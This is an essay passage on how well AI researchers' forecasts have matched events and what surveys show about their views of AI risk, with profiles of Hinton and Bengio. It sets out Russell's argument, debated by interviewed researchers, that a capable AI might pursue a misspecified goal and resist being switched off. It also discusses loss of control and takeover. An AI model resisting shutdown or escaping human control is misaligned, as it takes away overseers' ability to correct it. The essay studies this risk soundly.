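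The mathematics forecasts were the least accurate. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best student had scored 90. In September 2026, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Survey respondents thought such proofs would take until 2066, though a strict judge might object that the survey wanted a system that also came up with the theorems, whereas people had posed these problems long before. The Putnam and theorem-proving tasks were the only two of the 32 with a median chance of exactly 5% by 2026. Since both depend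 on mathematical ability, it is fairer to count them as one large mistake.

The forecast for laundry erred in the opposite direction and was at least two or three years too early. In October 2024 the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that could empty a dryer and fold a mixed pile of clothes, but much more slowly than a shop assistant. A program that writes essays can learn from billions of existing pages, but there is no comparable record of how people handle clothes.

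The forecast for a bestselling novel is hard to judge because an author who had a machine write one would have good reasons to keep quiet about it. Some evidence suggests that the quality of the prose is no longer the obstacle. In a 2025 experiment by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers preferred short passages from a model tuned on a famous author's books to other trained writers' imitations of that author. But the passages were only a few hundred words long, so the experiment did not test whether a model could write a plot that keeps people reading for 300 pages.

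### Radiologists and driverless cars

Some well-known researchers made their own predictions, which were often bolder than the survey's. The most famous is Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists. The longer of his two deadlines, ten years, passed in November 2026. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's scorecard of public predictions, lists it as missed.

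Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was plainly bad, and in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. He told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That defence is partly fair, since software now helps to read many kinds of scan. Respondents to the 2016 survey seem to have distinguished more carefully between a single task and a whole job. They expected AI to take 30 years to replace surgeons, much longer than for most of the narrow tasks.

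Predictions about driverless cars failed in a similar way. Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving car project, said in a 2015 talk that his elder son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that the team was determined he wouldn't need one. Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, only about a year after that deadline. But the service was limited to one sunny, carefully mapped area, and nearly every American teenager still needed a licence. Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and was not a researcher, promised in 2016 that one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none did.

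Sceptics made mistakes too. In January 2018 Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions, partly to counter such promises. He predicted that no American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo opened a very similar service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024.

Driverless trucks have taken longer. Survey respondents in 2016 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do a truck driver's whole job better and more cheaply by 2026. Aurora, which Urmson later co-founded, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, but put an observer back in the cab a few weeks later at the truck manufacturer's request. Driving one highway route in Texas is much less than the whole job, though a 50% forecast can't be badly wrong either way.

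### How later forecasters did

Forecasts made since ChatGPT's release have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress, even though people could follow that progress on standard tests. The underestimates began before ChatGPT. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest in which forecasters expected the best score on MMLU, a wide-ranging multiple-choice exam for language models, to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it reached 67.5%.

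Todd, a writer on AI, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to 18 months.

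Todd's record was mixed, although he had been more bullish than most. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He had also given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027. More than 1,000 AI researchers answered a similar question in the AI Impacts survey in December 2024, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment.

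Some forecasts went out of date almost immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. Respondents forecast how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

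People who expected very rapid progress did better, but not on every question. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 from the open survey of 421 volunteers whose median date for human-level AI was 2030. Their median forecast for the mathematics test FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They somewhat overestimated the score on a test of fixing software bugs, underestimated the score on a computer security test by 20 percentage points, and expected about half the revenue that three leading AI companies earned. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superhuman within about three years, overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later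 raised the figure to about 75%.

Todd's conclusion that nearly everyone underestimated AI is well supported for test scores and revenue, which are most of what he graded. It does not hold for some other predictions, such as those about radiologists and laundry.

### Whether near dates can support distant ones

Levermore thought that his result should make people trust the survey's long-term dates slightly more, though he admitted that he had found no evidence that people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades. Even a slight increase in trust may be too much, because a single technology can determine the outcome of several of the 32 tasks, so they are not separate tests. Language models accounted for five of the ten successes he counted. If language models had come a few years later, only five tasks would have been achieved, compared with the nine that respondents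 expected. Yet the respondents' Brier score would have improved to 0.11, because they had given four of the five language-model tasks only a 10% chance. Neither the number of tasks achieved compared with the number expected nor the Brier score is therefore a stable guide to how well respondents understood the field.

The survey's definition of human-level AI covered every task, so the date depends on whichever task takes AI the longest. Someone could be exactly right about essays and code and still be decades off about human-level AI because of plumbing. The survey gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2025. It didn't happen, but this is weak evidence against the forecast, since it favours someone who had said 1% over someone who had said 10% by odds of only 1.1 to 1.

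Among Epoch AI's volunteers, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the 2025 test scores about as well as those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's scores but disagree about how much further AI has to go after that, so accurate short-term forecasts do not show whose long-term forecast is right.

The best evidence about the distant dates comes from the few narrow tasks that respondents considered distant. Only three of the 32 had a median more than 20 years away: the Putnam, publishable theorems and the bestselling novel. AI did the first two within about ten years. The median for theorems was 50 years, although the median for machines that could do every task, including proving theorems, was only 40. This suggests that respondents who gave a date several decades away often meant little more than that they could not see how the task would be done. That made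 their 2016 forecasts for mathematics too late, whereas earlier researchers who couldn't see the obstacles had made forecasts that were far too early. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) records that Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

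## How much risk researchers saw and what they wanted done

Researchers' opinions on whether advanced AI would be good or bad for humanity are evidence of how many of them took the danger seriously and what they thought should happen next. These opinions can't now be checked against events in the way that their forecasts of when AI would write essays or fold laundry can.

The surveys used nearly the same question each time. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point, then divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Because of that assumption, someone who thinks HLMI has a 60% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad effect if it does, would answer 5%, even though they give that outcome only a 3% chance overall.

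### The early polls

Researchers disagreed about the risks of AI long before deep learning. Müller and Bostrom mention a poll that Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, reported in 1973. Michie had asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

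In their survey of 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom called the worst outcome an "existential catastrophe". The table gives the average percentage each group assigned to each outcome.

| Group | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited authors | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| Greek AI association | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| General intelligence conferences | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
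| Philosophy of AI conference | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| Everyone | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

(These figures come from the published paper. A web summary by PT-AI, the philosophy conference, gives 19% for the worst outcome, but its five figures add up to 110%.)

Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad result. That was true of the two conference groups, who supplied most of the replies, but the most-cited authors put the chance at about one in five. They gave catastrophe an 8% chance, a third of the general intelligence group's estimate. The general intelligence group also thought an extremely good outcome was more likely than the most-cited authors did. People who had built their careers around human-level AI apparently expected it to have very large effects, whether good or bad.

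Some people objected to the survey itself. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". The averages exclude people like him, who might have put the chance of catastrophe at zero or refused to assume that high-level machine intelligence would ever exist.

Averages are also sensitive to a few high answers. If four people say 2% and a fifth says 60%, the average is 13.6% but the median is 2%. Later surveys usually reported medians, so the difference between the 18% of 2013 and the 5% of 2016 doesn't mean that researchers had stopped worrying.

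### A median of one in twenty

In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues gave human extinction as their example of an extremely bad outcome. The median probabilities were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. These add up to only 80% because each median was taken separately, so together they may not match any one respondent's answers.

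Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question in 2019, and Grace and colleagues repeated the original in 2022 and 2023.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, median | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad, median | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad, average | not given | not given | 14% | 9% |
| Gave extremely bad at least 10% | not given | not given | 48% | 38% |

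The low figure for 2019 probably doesn't reflect a temporary drop in researchers' concern. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 question was not identical. Most respondents to that question were thinking of machines that could do over 90% of paid tasks, not every task. People also tend to choose round numbers when unsure, so a modest difference in opinion could move the median from 5% to 2%.

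The fall in "extremely good" from 20% to 10% is harder to attribute to wording, because the 2016 and 2022 surveys used the same question. Researchers had become less hopeful about the best outcome before ChatGPT appeared. The median for the worst outcome did not change, but the share who thought an extremely bad outcome at least 50% likely rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, according to *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, a 2023 post by Katja Grace.

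Grace (2022) reported that 25% of that year's respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero and 48% put it at 10% or more. The median was 5%, but only about a quarter of respondents gave an answer between zero and 10%, so "the typical researcher sees a 5% risk" describes a rather small part of the field.

People have correctly quoted these surveys to show both that researchers were optimistic and that many saw a serious danger. Suppose a researcher answers 15% extremely good, 50% good, 20% neutral, 10% bad and 5% extremely bad. This person considers a good outcome more than four times as likely as a bad one, but also sees a one in twenty chance of something like extinction. In 2023, 68% of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. About a third of all respondents were therefore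 optimists who saw a substantial risk of disaster. Of those who considered bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

"Extremely bad" might cover many things besides extinction, so the 2022 survey also asked some respondents directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One group of about 150 estimated the chance that AI advances would cause this, and another group estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause it. The medians were between 5% and 10%, which suggests that respondents had mostly taken "extremely bad" to mean extinction or something close to it. But the answers were not very consistent. In 2023, 47% answered at least 10% to the first question and 51% did so to the second. The difference could be chance, but if respondents had been reasoning carefully about causes,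 the second figure should have been clearly lower, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster.

Many respondents who saw some risk also thought that other people worried for bad reasons. In 2022, 59% said that concerns about future risks from AI were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. AI Impacts had asked in 2016 what the misunderstandings were, and 74 people described some. The most common answer, from 13 of them, was that people underestimated how far away human-level AI was at the current rate of progress, while only two said that people overestimated it. Others blamed science fiction or the belief that AI would be conscious or human-like. A researcher could reject the robot uprisings seen in films for these reasons and still worry about a machine with a badly chosen goal.

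### An important problem that could wait

Respondents to the 2016 survey read a short extract in which Stuart Russell explained that second worry. He argued that a capable system pursuing a misspecified objective would give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted. Respondents then answered three questions about the extract.

Seventy percent of respondents thought Russell's argument pointed at a problem that was at least moderately important. This included 5% who said it was among the most important problems in the field, 34% who called it important and 31% who called it moderately important. Another 19% thought it unimportant, and 11% said it was not a real problem. The largest group, 42%, thought the problem was about as hard as others in AI, while about a third thought it harder and a quarter thought it easier.

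The survey then asked how valuable it was to work on the problem at the time, compared with other problems in AI. 63% said it was less valuable or much less valuable, and 8% said it was more valuable. If the same people answered all three questions, at least a third of them must have thought the problem was important but less valuable to work on in 2016 than other AI problems.

There is nothing incoherent about that. How much good a year of research does depends on the size of the problem and on the chance that the results will still be useful when somebody needs them. Imagine a researcher who thinks controlling advanced AI matters five times as much as the average problem in the field, but expects HLMI in 45 years and gives today's methods only a 10% chance of applying to it. A year spent on control is then worth

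5 × 0.1 = 0.5

of a year spent on an average problem whose results are certain to be used. If the researcher raises that 10% to 30%, the answer becomes 1.5 and control is the better choice. Russell and Andrew Ng could have agreed on how serious the problem was and still disagreed about what to do, simply because they would have put different numbers in the second place. The comparison was also a demanding one, since a respondent could rate the work "less valuable" than speech recognition or medical imaging and still want somebody to do it.

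Most respondents did not expect a sudden leap, which was another reason for patience. The survey described the argument that once AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster in under five years. Half of the respondents thought this argument unlikely to be right, and 29% thought it likely. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 50% chance within thirty years. A thirty-year gap would give researchers time to study human-level machines before they had to worry about vastly superior ones.

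Opinion moved partway towards Russell's view. By 2023, 54% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, up from 39%, and 57% considered it harder than other problems, up from a third. They also rated work on it as more urgent than respondents had in 2016, but still did not, on the whole, think it more valuable than work on other problems in AI.

### Support for more safety research

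Every survey from 2016 on included a question about whether society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did. In 2016, 49% of respondents wanted more or much more priority, according to later papers (the original paper gives 48%), and about one in nine wanted less. The share who wanted more or much more was 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

Zhang and colleagues also found 68% in 2019, but they used a definition of safety research that was easier to support: work to make AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. The 2022 survey returned to the 2016 definition, which covers research aimed mainly at reducing risks and not at making systems more capable, and also found 68%. The increase since 2016 therefore can't be the result of a more appealing definition. It may even understate how much views changed, since the question asked about priority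 relative to the present. Safety research had grown in those six years, so a person whose views had stayed the same would have had less reason to ask for more.

It is less clear what respondents wanted more of. The survey's examples included research on long-term existential risks, but also ways to make it easier to understand how a system works, mathematical proofs that programs behave correctly, and policy research on spreading the benefits of AI. A respondent who cared only about explaining why a bank's software had refused a loan could have answered "much more". The question also didn't mention any trade-off. Saying that society should give a subject more priority is easier than giving up one's own grant for it, and the answers about Russell's problem suggest that fewer researchers would have done that.

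### Companies, armies and what to publish

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest record of what researchers thought about decisions on AI that are not for them alone to make. It reports on the governance questions in the 2019 survey, which 524 people answered in whole or in part, and compares some of the results with a 2018 poll of 2,000 American adults.

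Each respondent rated five issues, drawn at random from a list of 13, on how important it was for companies and governments to manage them over the next ten years. On a scale from 0 to 3, nearly all the issues averaged around 2.5. The top five included both present harms and accidents: bias in criminal justice, the safety of driverless cars, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. Researchers rated unemployment, bias in hiring and the alignment of AI with human values lower than the American public did. The biggest difference was over competition between the United States and China, which the public rated 2.52 and researchers 1.77. Researchers may have thought this risk unimportant or doubted that companies and governments could do much about it.

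The survey also asked how far respondents would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, again on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations and international research bodies such as the physics laboratory CERN scored highest, at above 2, but had very little say in how anyone built AI. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Among companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft did relatively well. The three Chinese companies on the list scored lower than every American firm except Facebook, which came last of the American firms.

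The American public held almost the opposite view. They gave the United Nations a score of 1.06 and the American military 1.56, one of their highest scores for any institution. Researchers working in the United States gave the American military 0.73. Differences in question wording between the two polls are unlikely to explain such large gaps on their own. The public's answer may have had little to do with AI, since 83% of American adults in another poll had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to act in the public's interest.

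Researchers distrusted armies but did not oppose every military use of AI. The survey asked respondents about other researchers in their country working on three kinds of military project. For lethal autonomous weapons, 58% were strongly opposed, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for logistics, such as planning the delivery of supplies. Overall, logistics work drew slightly more support than opposition. Respondents also backed Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, the drone video programme, by 59% to 9%.

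About 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Saying this is easier than doing it, and of the thousands of Google employees who protested against Maven, only about a dozen resigned. Maven did not involve weapons that chose their own targets, so a decision to build such weapons might have led to more resignations, but probably not by almost a third of the staff. The figures are better evidence of what researchers found unacceptable than of what they would have done if an employer had gone ahead with it.

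Researchers were also willing to accept some limits on their own work. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, which began a few months before the survey, had annoyed many in the field, who were used to sharing their work openly. Zhang and colleagues asked whether research institutions should seriously discuss the ethical implications of work that might do harm before publishing it. A majority (59%) agreed, but only 20% agreed strongly. While 84% said that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Most respondents thought that researchers should normally share models but allowed for exceptions. The year after the survey, NeurIPS required authors to write about the likely impact of their research, and rejected four papers on ethical grounds.

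### Language researchers in the spring of 2022

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, were the people closest to what became ChatGPT. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed them in May and June 2022, asking whether they agreed or disagreed with a series of deliberately contentious statements. The results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all who qualified. Americans and Twitter users were probably overrepresented.

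One statement was that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed. Some who disagreed commented that the comparison with nuclear war was far too strong and that they would have accepted a milder version. Others objected to the word "decisions", because people choose the data, design and use of a system and are responsible for the results. The 36% therefore leaves out some respondents who were worried about serious harm. The word "plausible" is also vague. Some people may call a 1% chance plausible, while others use the word only for things that could easily happen, so the figure can't be turned into a probability or compared directly with the 5% from the other surveys.

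Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) were more likely to agree than respondents as a whole. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups had seen more harm from existing technology and were less confident that people would manage future technology well. If so, concern about present harms sometimes led to concern about catastrophe rather than competing with it.

Language researchers were at least as hopeful as the machine learning researchers in the other surveys. Most (87%) expected future NLP research to do more good than harm, and 23% of all respondents expected this but also thought a catastrophe plausible. Fewer than half (41%) agreed that governments should regulate the development and use of NLP systems, while 59% thought it unethical to release a system that people could easily use to do harm.

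The survey also asked people to guess how their colleagues would answer, and their guesses were least accurate on scaling. The statement was that existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP, given all the computing power and data that might become available this century. Respondents expected 47% of their colleagues to agree, but only 17% did, five months before ChatGPT was released. The statement was extreme, though, and 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence.

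### Why researchers accepted or rejected the arguments

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, talked to 97 AI researchers about advanced AI and its risks. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 of them were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021.

Gates often used the example of an AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximise profit, avoid exploiting people, keep some money in the bank and not cause side effects. Nobody knows how to write all of that as a formula, so the system may pursue something slightly different. Gates then asked what the researcher thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this was dangerous.

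At some point in the conversation, 55 people accepted this argument, while 40 never did. Fifty-eight rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both. Many of them were working through the problem aloud rather than giving Gates a settled opinion. Most had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the usual name for the problem of making a system's goals match people's. Thirty of those who accepted the argument had not heard of AI alignment before.

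Some who rejected the argument thought that engineers would solve the problem in the ordinary course of making AI work, since a system that misunderstands its instructions is a bad product. Others said that people would catch dangerous behaviour by testing systems before using them, or that no sensible designer would choose such an objective. These replies resemble Yann LeCun's, and they depend on people noticing faults while they are still small. Others objected that humans are not aligned with one another either. Companies already employ executives whose goals differ from the shareholders', and society copes. This is a fair point about a machine with roughly human abilities, but a weaker one about a machine that could outwit everyone supervising it.

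Gates also asked the researchers about the second half of Russell's argument, that a highly intelligent system would have an incentive to prevent people from switching it off. They were again divided. The main objections were that designers would not build a system with such an incentive, and that people or other AI systems would be watching it. Seventeen researchers said they were more worried about people misusing AI than about AI pursuing the wrong goal.

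Researchers' views seem to have depended partly on their field. More than 60% of those in reinforcement learning and robotics accepted the argument about objectives, but fewer than half of those in computer vision and language did. Researchers who train agents by reward have usually watched one collect points in an unintended way, as OpenAI's boat did, while those who train programs to label photographs see fewer surprises of this kind. The sample included only a handful of people from each field, so the difference is only suggestive. The same caution applies to the finding that none of the language researchers expected human-level AI within 50 years.

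Few researchers wanted to change their own work. Of the 55 who discussed this with Gates, 13 were potentially interested in alignment research, and nearly all of those first wanted to learn more or have a specific question to work on. Others said that it was not their area, or that they would need to see the problem in existing systems. This fits the survey answers in which people called Russell's problem important but not especially valuable to work on. It also adds a more ordinary explanation, which is that researchers already have skills, funding and half-finished papers in their own areas, and these make it harder to persuade them with an argument about the distant future.

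The interviews were not neutral measurements. Gates introduced the question about dates by describing the rapid progress from the 2012 ImageNet result to GPT-3, did not ask everybody the same questions, and sometimes skipped one to avoid irritating a sceptic. Five or six months later, 51% of the participants said the hour-long conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, which suggests that many of them had probably not thought about the subject in much depth before.

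### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Critics of the surveys stress that knowing how to train a neural network does not teach anyone to estimate the chance of human extinction. Few respondents had studied the question, and in the 2022 and 2023 surveys only about 10% said they had thought extensively about the social effects of AI more intelligent than people. Katja Grace herself said the 5% in the first survey could turn out to be a "misuse of small probabilities". People who think an outcome is unlikely but can't rule it out may write 5% because it is a small round number, not because they put the chance at one in twenty.

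Experimental evidence supports this suspicion, though it doesn't come from AI researchers. Grace and colleagues describe a study in which Ezra Karger and others asked American college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI in two ways. The estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples. Researchers are more used to numbers and might be less easily swayed, but no one has tried the experiment on them.

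Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents are not skilled forecasters, but argue that nobody else has an established method for such questions either. They add that people who know the technology are among those best placed to make an informed guess, and that the average of many rough guesses is often better than a single one. They also found that respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, so ignorance alone does not explain the worry.

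The last of these replies is weaker than it looks, because people who already worry about a danger are more likely to spend time thinking about it. Averaging removes errors that differ from one person to the next, but not an error that everyone shares, such as treating 5% as the natural way to write "a small chance". In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues had argued that experts might foresee progress in AI because technical progress is often surprisingly regular. That is a reason to listen to researchers about when advances will come, but it doesn't apply to extinction, because there is no past trend to extend.

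Other groups gave very different answers. In a forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. Superforecasters are better at handling small probabilities, but they have underestimated progress in AI more than the experts have, so we can't tell from their records which group to believe.

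Müller and Bostrom wrote that the purpose of their survey was to "gauge the perception", and it is safest to treat all of these numbers as measures of what researchers believed. They are good evidence that by 2022 most researchers who replied saw a real chance of disaster, since only a quarter put it at zero, but poor evidence that the risk itself was 5% rather than 0.5%.

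## How researchers later explained their earlier views

People who know how something turned out tend to misremember what they expected. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, most overstated the chances they had given to events they believed had happened. Researchers who explained after ChatGPT's release what they had thought about AI in 2015 could easily have made the same mistake, so it helps to compare their accounts with what they said and wrote at the time.

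### Geoffrey Hinton

In 2015 a journalist heard Hinton talking to Nick Bostrom after a meeting at the Royal Society in London. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) reports that Hinton expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070" and placed himself "in the camp that is hopeless". Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good. Hinton replied that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

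The journalist also asked whether people could control such a machine. Hinton said this was like asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", but that otherwise less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

In May 2023 Hinton left Google and said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, as Fortune (2023) reported. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think this was 30 to 50 years away or even longer. Two months earlier he had told CBS that his old estimate was 20 to 50 years, so his accounts differed on the lower figure. He had already expressed doubts about control in 2015, when he thought the problem would arise in 2070. That date was 55 years away, which fits what he told the *Times*.

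Hinton gave two main reasons for changing his mind. One was that language models seemed to understand text. He had long thought that explaining why a joke was funny would be a good test, and in 2022 Google's PaLM model could do it. The other was that backpropagation might be a better way of learning than whatever the brain uses. In Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he pointed out that language models have far fewer connections than a brain but hold perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the models were also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

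The other reason was that digital systems can share what they learn. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of a network and gives each one different text to read. Each copy works out how its weights should change, the computers average the changes, and every copy then has the benefit of all the reading. People have to explain things to each other, which is slow. Bengio later put the speed of speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, dictating one 16-bit change for each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights would take about 2,300 years. (The comparison flatters computers, since many of those changes would carry very little information.)

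For years, engineers had been training networks that shared what they learned. Google researchers, including Andrew Ng, described such a system in 2012. Hinton therefore already knew in 2015 that networks could do this, but he later changed his opinion of how much a network could learn.

Hinton has since shortened his estimates. In April 2025 he expected superintelligence in 4 to 19 years, according to PPC Land, and was especially worried about AI agents because they can act as well as answer questions. He also began to argue that AI needs something like maternal instincts, which Zhao (2025) discusses in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. The mother and baby had been his one exception in 2015, and he now hoped that engineers could copy that relationship, though nobody has shown how.

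In October 2026 he joined 400 scientists who called for a global body to contain AI. Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026) reports that he was also answering Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who had attacked his past predictions. In November he warned of an AI "Chernobyl" in an interview with Kennedy, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026).

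Hinton's explanation of his own role in developing AI has changed more than his view of its dangers. In 2015 he admitted that he did the research because he enjoyed discovery, rather than offering the usual justifications. In 2023 he told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work. In late 2025 he told Zhao that he did not feel very guilty, because without him AI's development might have been delayed by "a week or two".

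Somebody else would probably have done it, since a Swiss group was already winning smaller image contests with similar networks in 2011. But the Toronto network had no deep learning rivals at ImageNet in 2012, so a delay of several months or even a year or two seems more likely than a week. The 2015 answer is also a more believable account of his motives, because it didn't excuse him.

### Yoshua Bengio

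Bengio's account is longer and more self-critical. On 31 May 2023, a BBC headline reported that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He had never said so, and he wrote an essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, to explain what he did think. The essay starts in 1986, when he began doing research. For most of the time since, he had wanted to understand the principles of intelligence and had not thought about misuse, because the work was academic and its results were so far from human abilities.

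As companies took up deep learning in the 2010s, Yoshua Bengio became more interested in its effects on society. He helped produce the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, and supported rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He then read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which came out in 2019. He accepted the argument about losing control of AI intellectually, but still believed AI research was on a good course. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that society would gain a great deal from AI long before then. He also expected human-level AI to work quite differently from existing systems, which made it hard to see how anyone could design safety measures for it. Andrew Ng had made the same argument when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

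When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio looked for its mistakes and found some. Over the next month or two he became more and more impressed by its command of language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was clearly better at reasoning, although OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. Bengio had written papers about what AI still lacked for deliberate reasoning, and had spent more than two years on a method that might supply it. He thought that if scaling was already closing part of the gap, his method or a similar one might close the rest. He was now 90% confident in a range of 5 to 20 years, or roughly 2028 to 2043.

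He signed the open letter that called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He said he read more about AI safety only after that, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio's remarks in the 2010s support this account. In 2015 he told *Popular Science* that researchers would be "baffled" if they could soon build a machine as intelligent as a mouse. In October 2019, when LeCun was arguing with Russell on Facebook, Bengio asked LeCun how he would answer Russell's point, as one would expect from somebody who found the argument interesting but not urgent.

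Bengio calls it "wrong and short-sighted" to have ignored that people could use his research for harm as well as good. He says he paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of AI, and had never considered that some knowledge might be dangerous or that some code should not be available to everyone. He also says he had been "looking the other way", which is a different kind of mistake from misjudging how soon something would happen.

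He says he looked away because researchers want to believe their work is good. The thought that their careers may have contributed to something terrible is painful, so they find reassuring arguments or stop thinking about the subject. He believes this partly explains why intelligent colleagues disagree so strongly. He adds that people who worry about AI, including himself, have biases too.

The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish who is right. A sceptic could just as well suggest that worried researchers like to think their work is important enough to end the world. Bengio also had a respectable reason for his earlier calm, because he sincerely believed that the danger was decades or centuries away. More usefully, he distinguishes the caution of a scientist, who doesn't claim that something will happen without good evidence, from that of a decision-maker, who prepares for it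 if the consequences could be severe enough. He thinks researchers applied the first kind to a question that needed the second.

Yoshua Bengio remains worried. In 2025 he started LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI without goals of its own, and in late November 2026 he told CBS News that "we're racing towards huge dangers".

### LeCun and Ng

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Hinton and Bengio. He had tried the same chatbots but thought his two friends had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. He believed that fluent language makes a system seem far more intelligent than it is, and that language models cannot lead to human-level AI by themselves.

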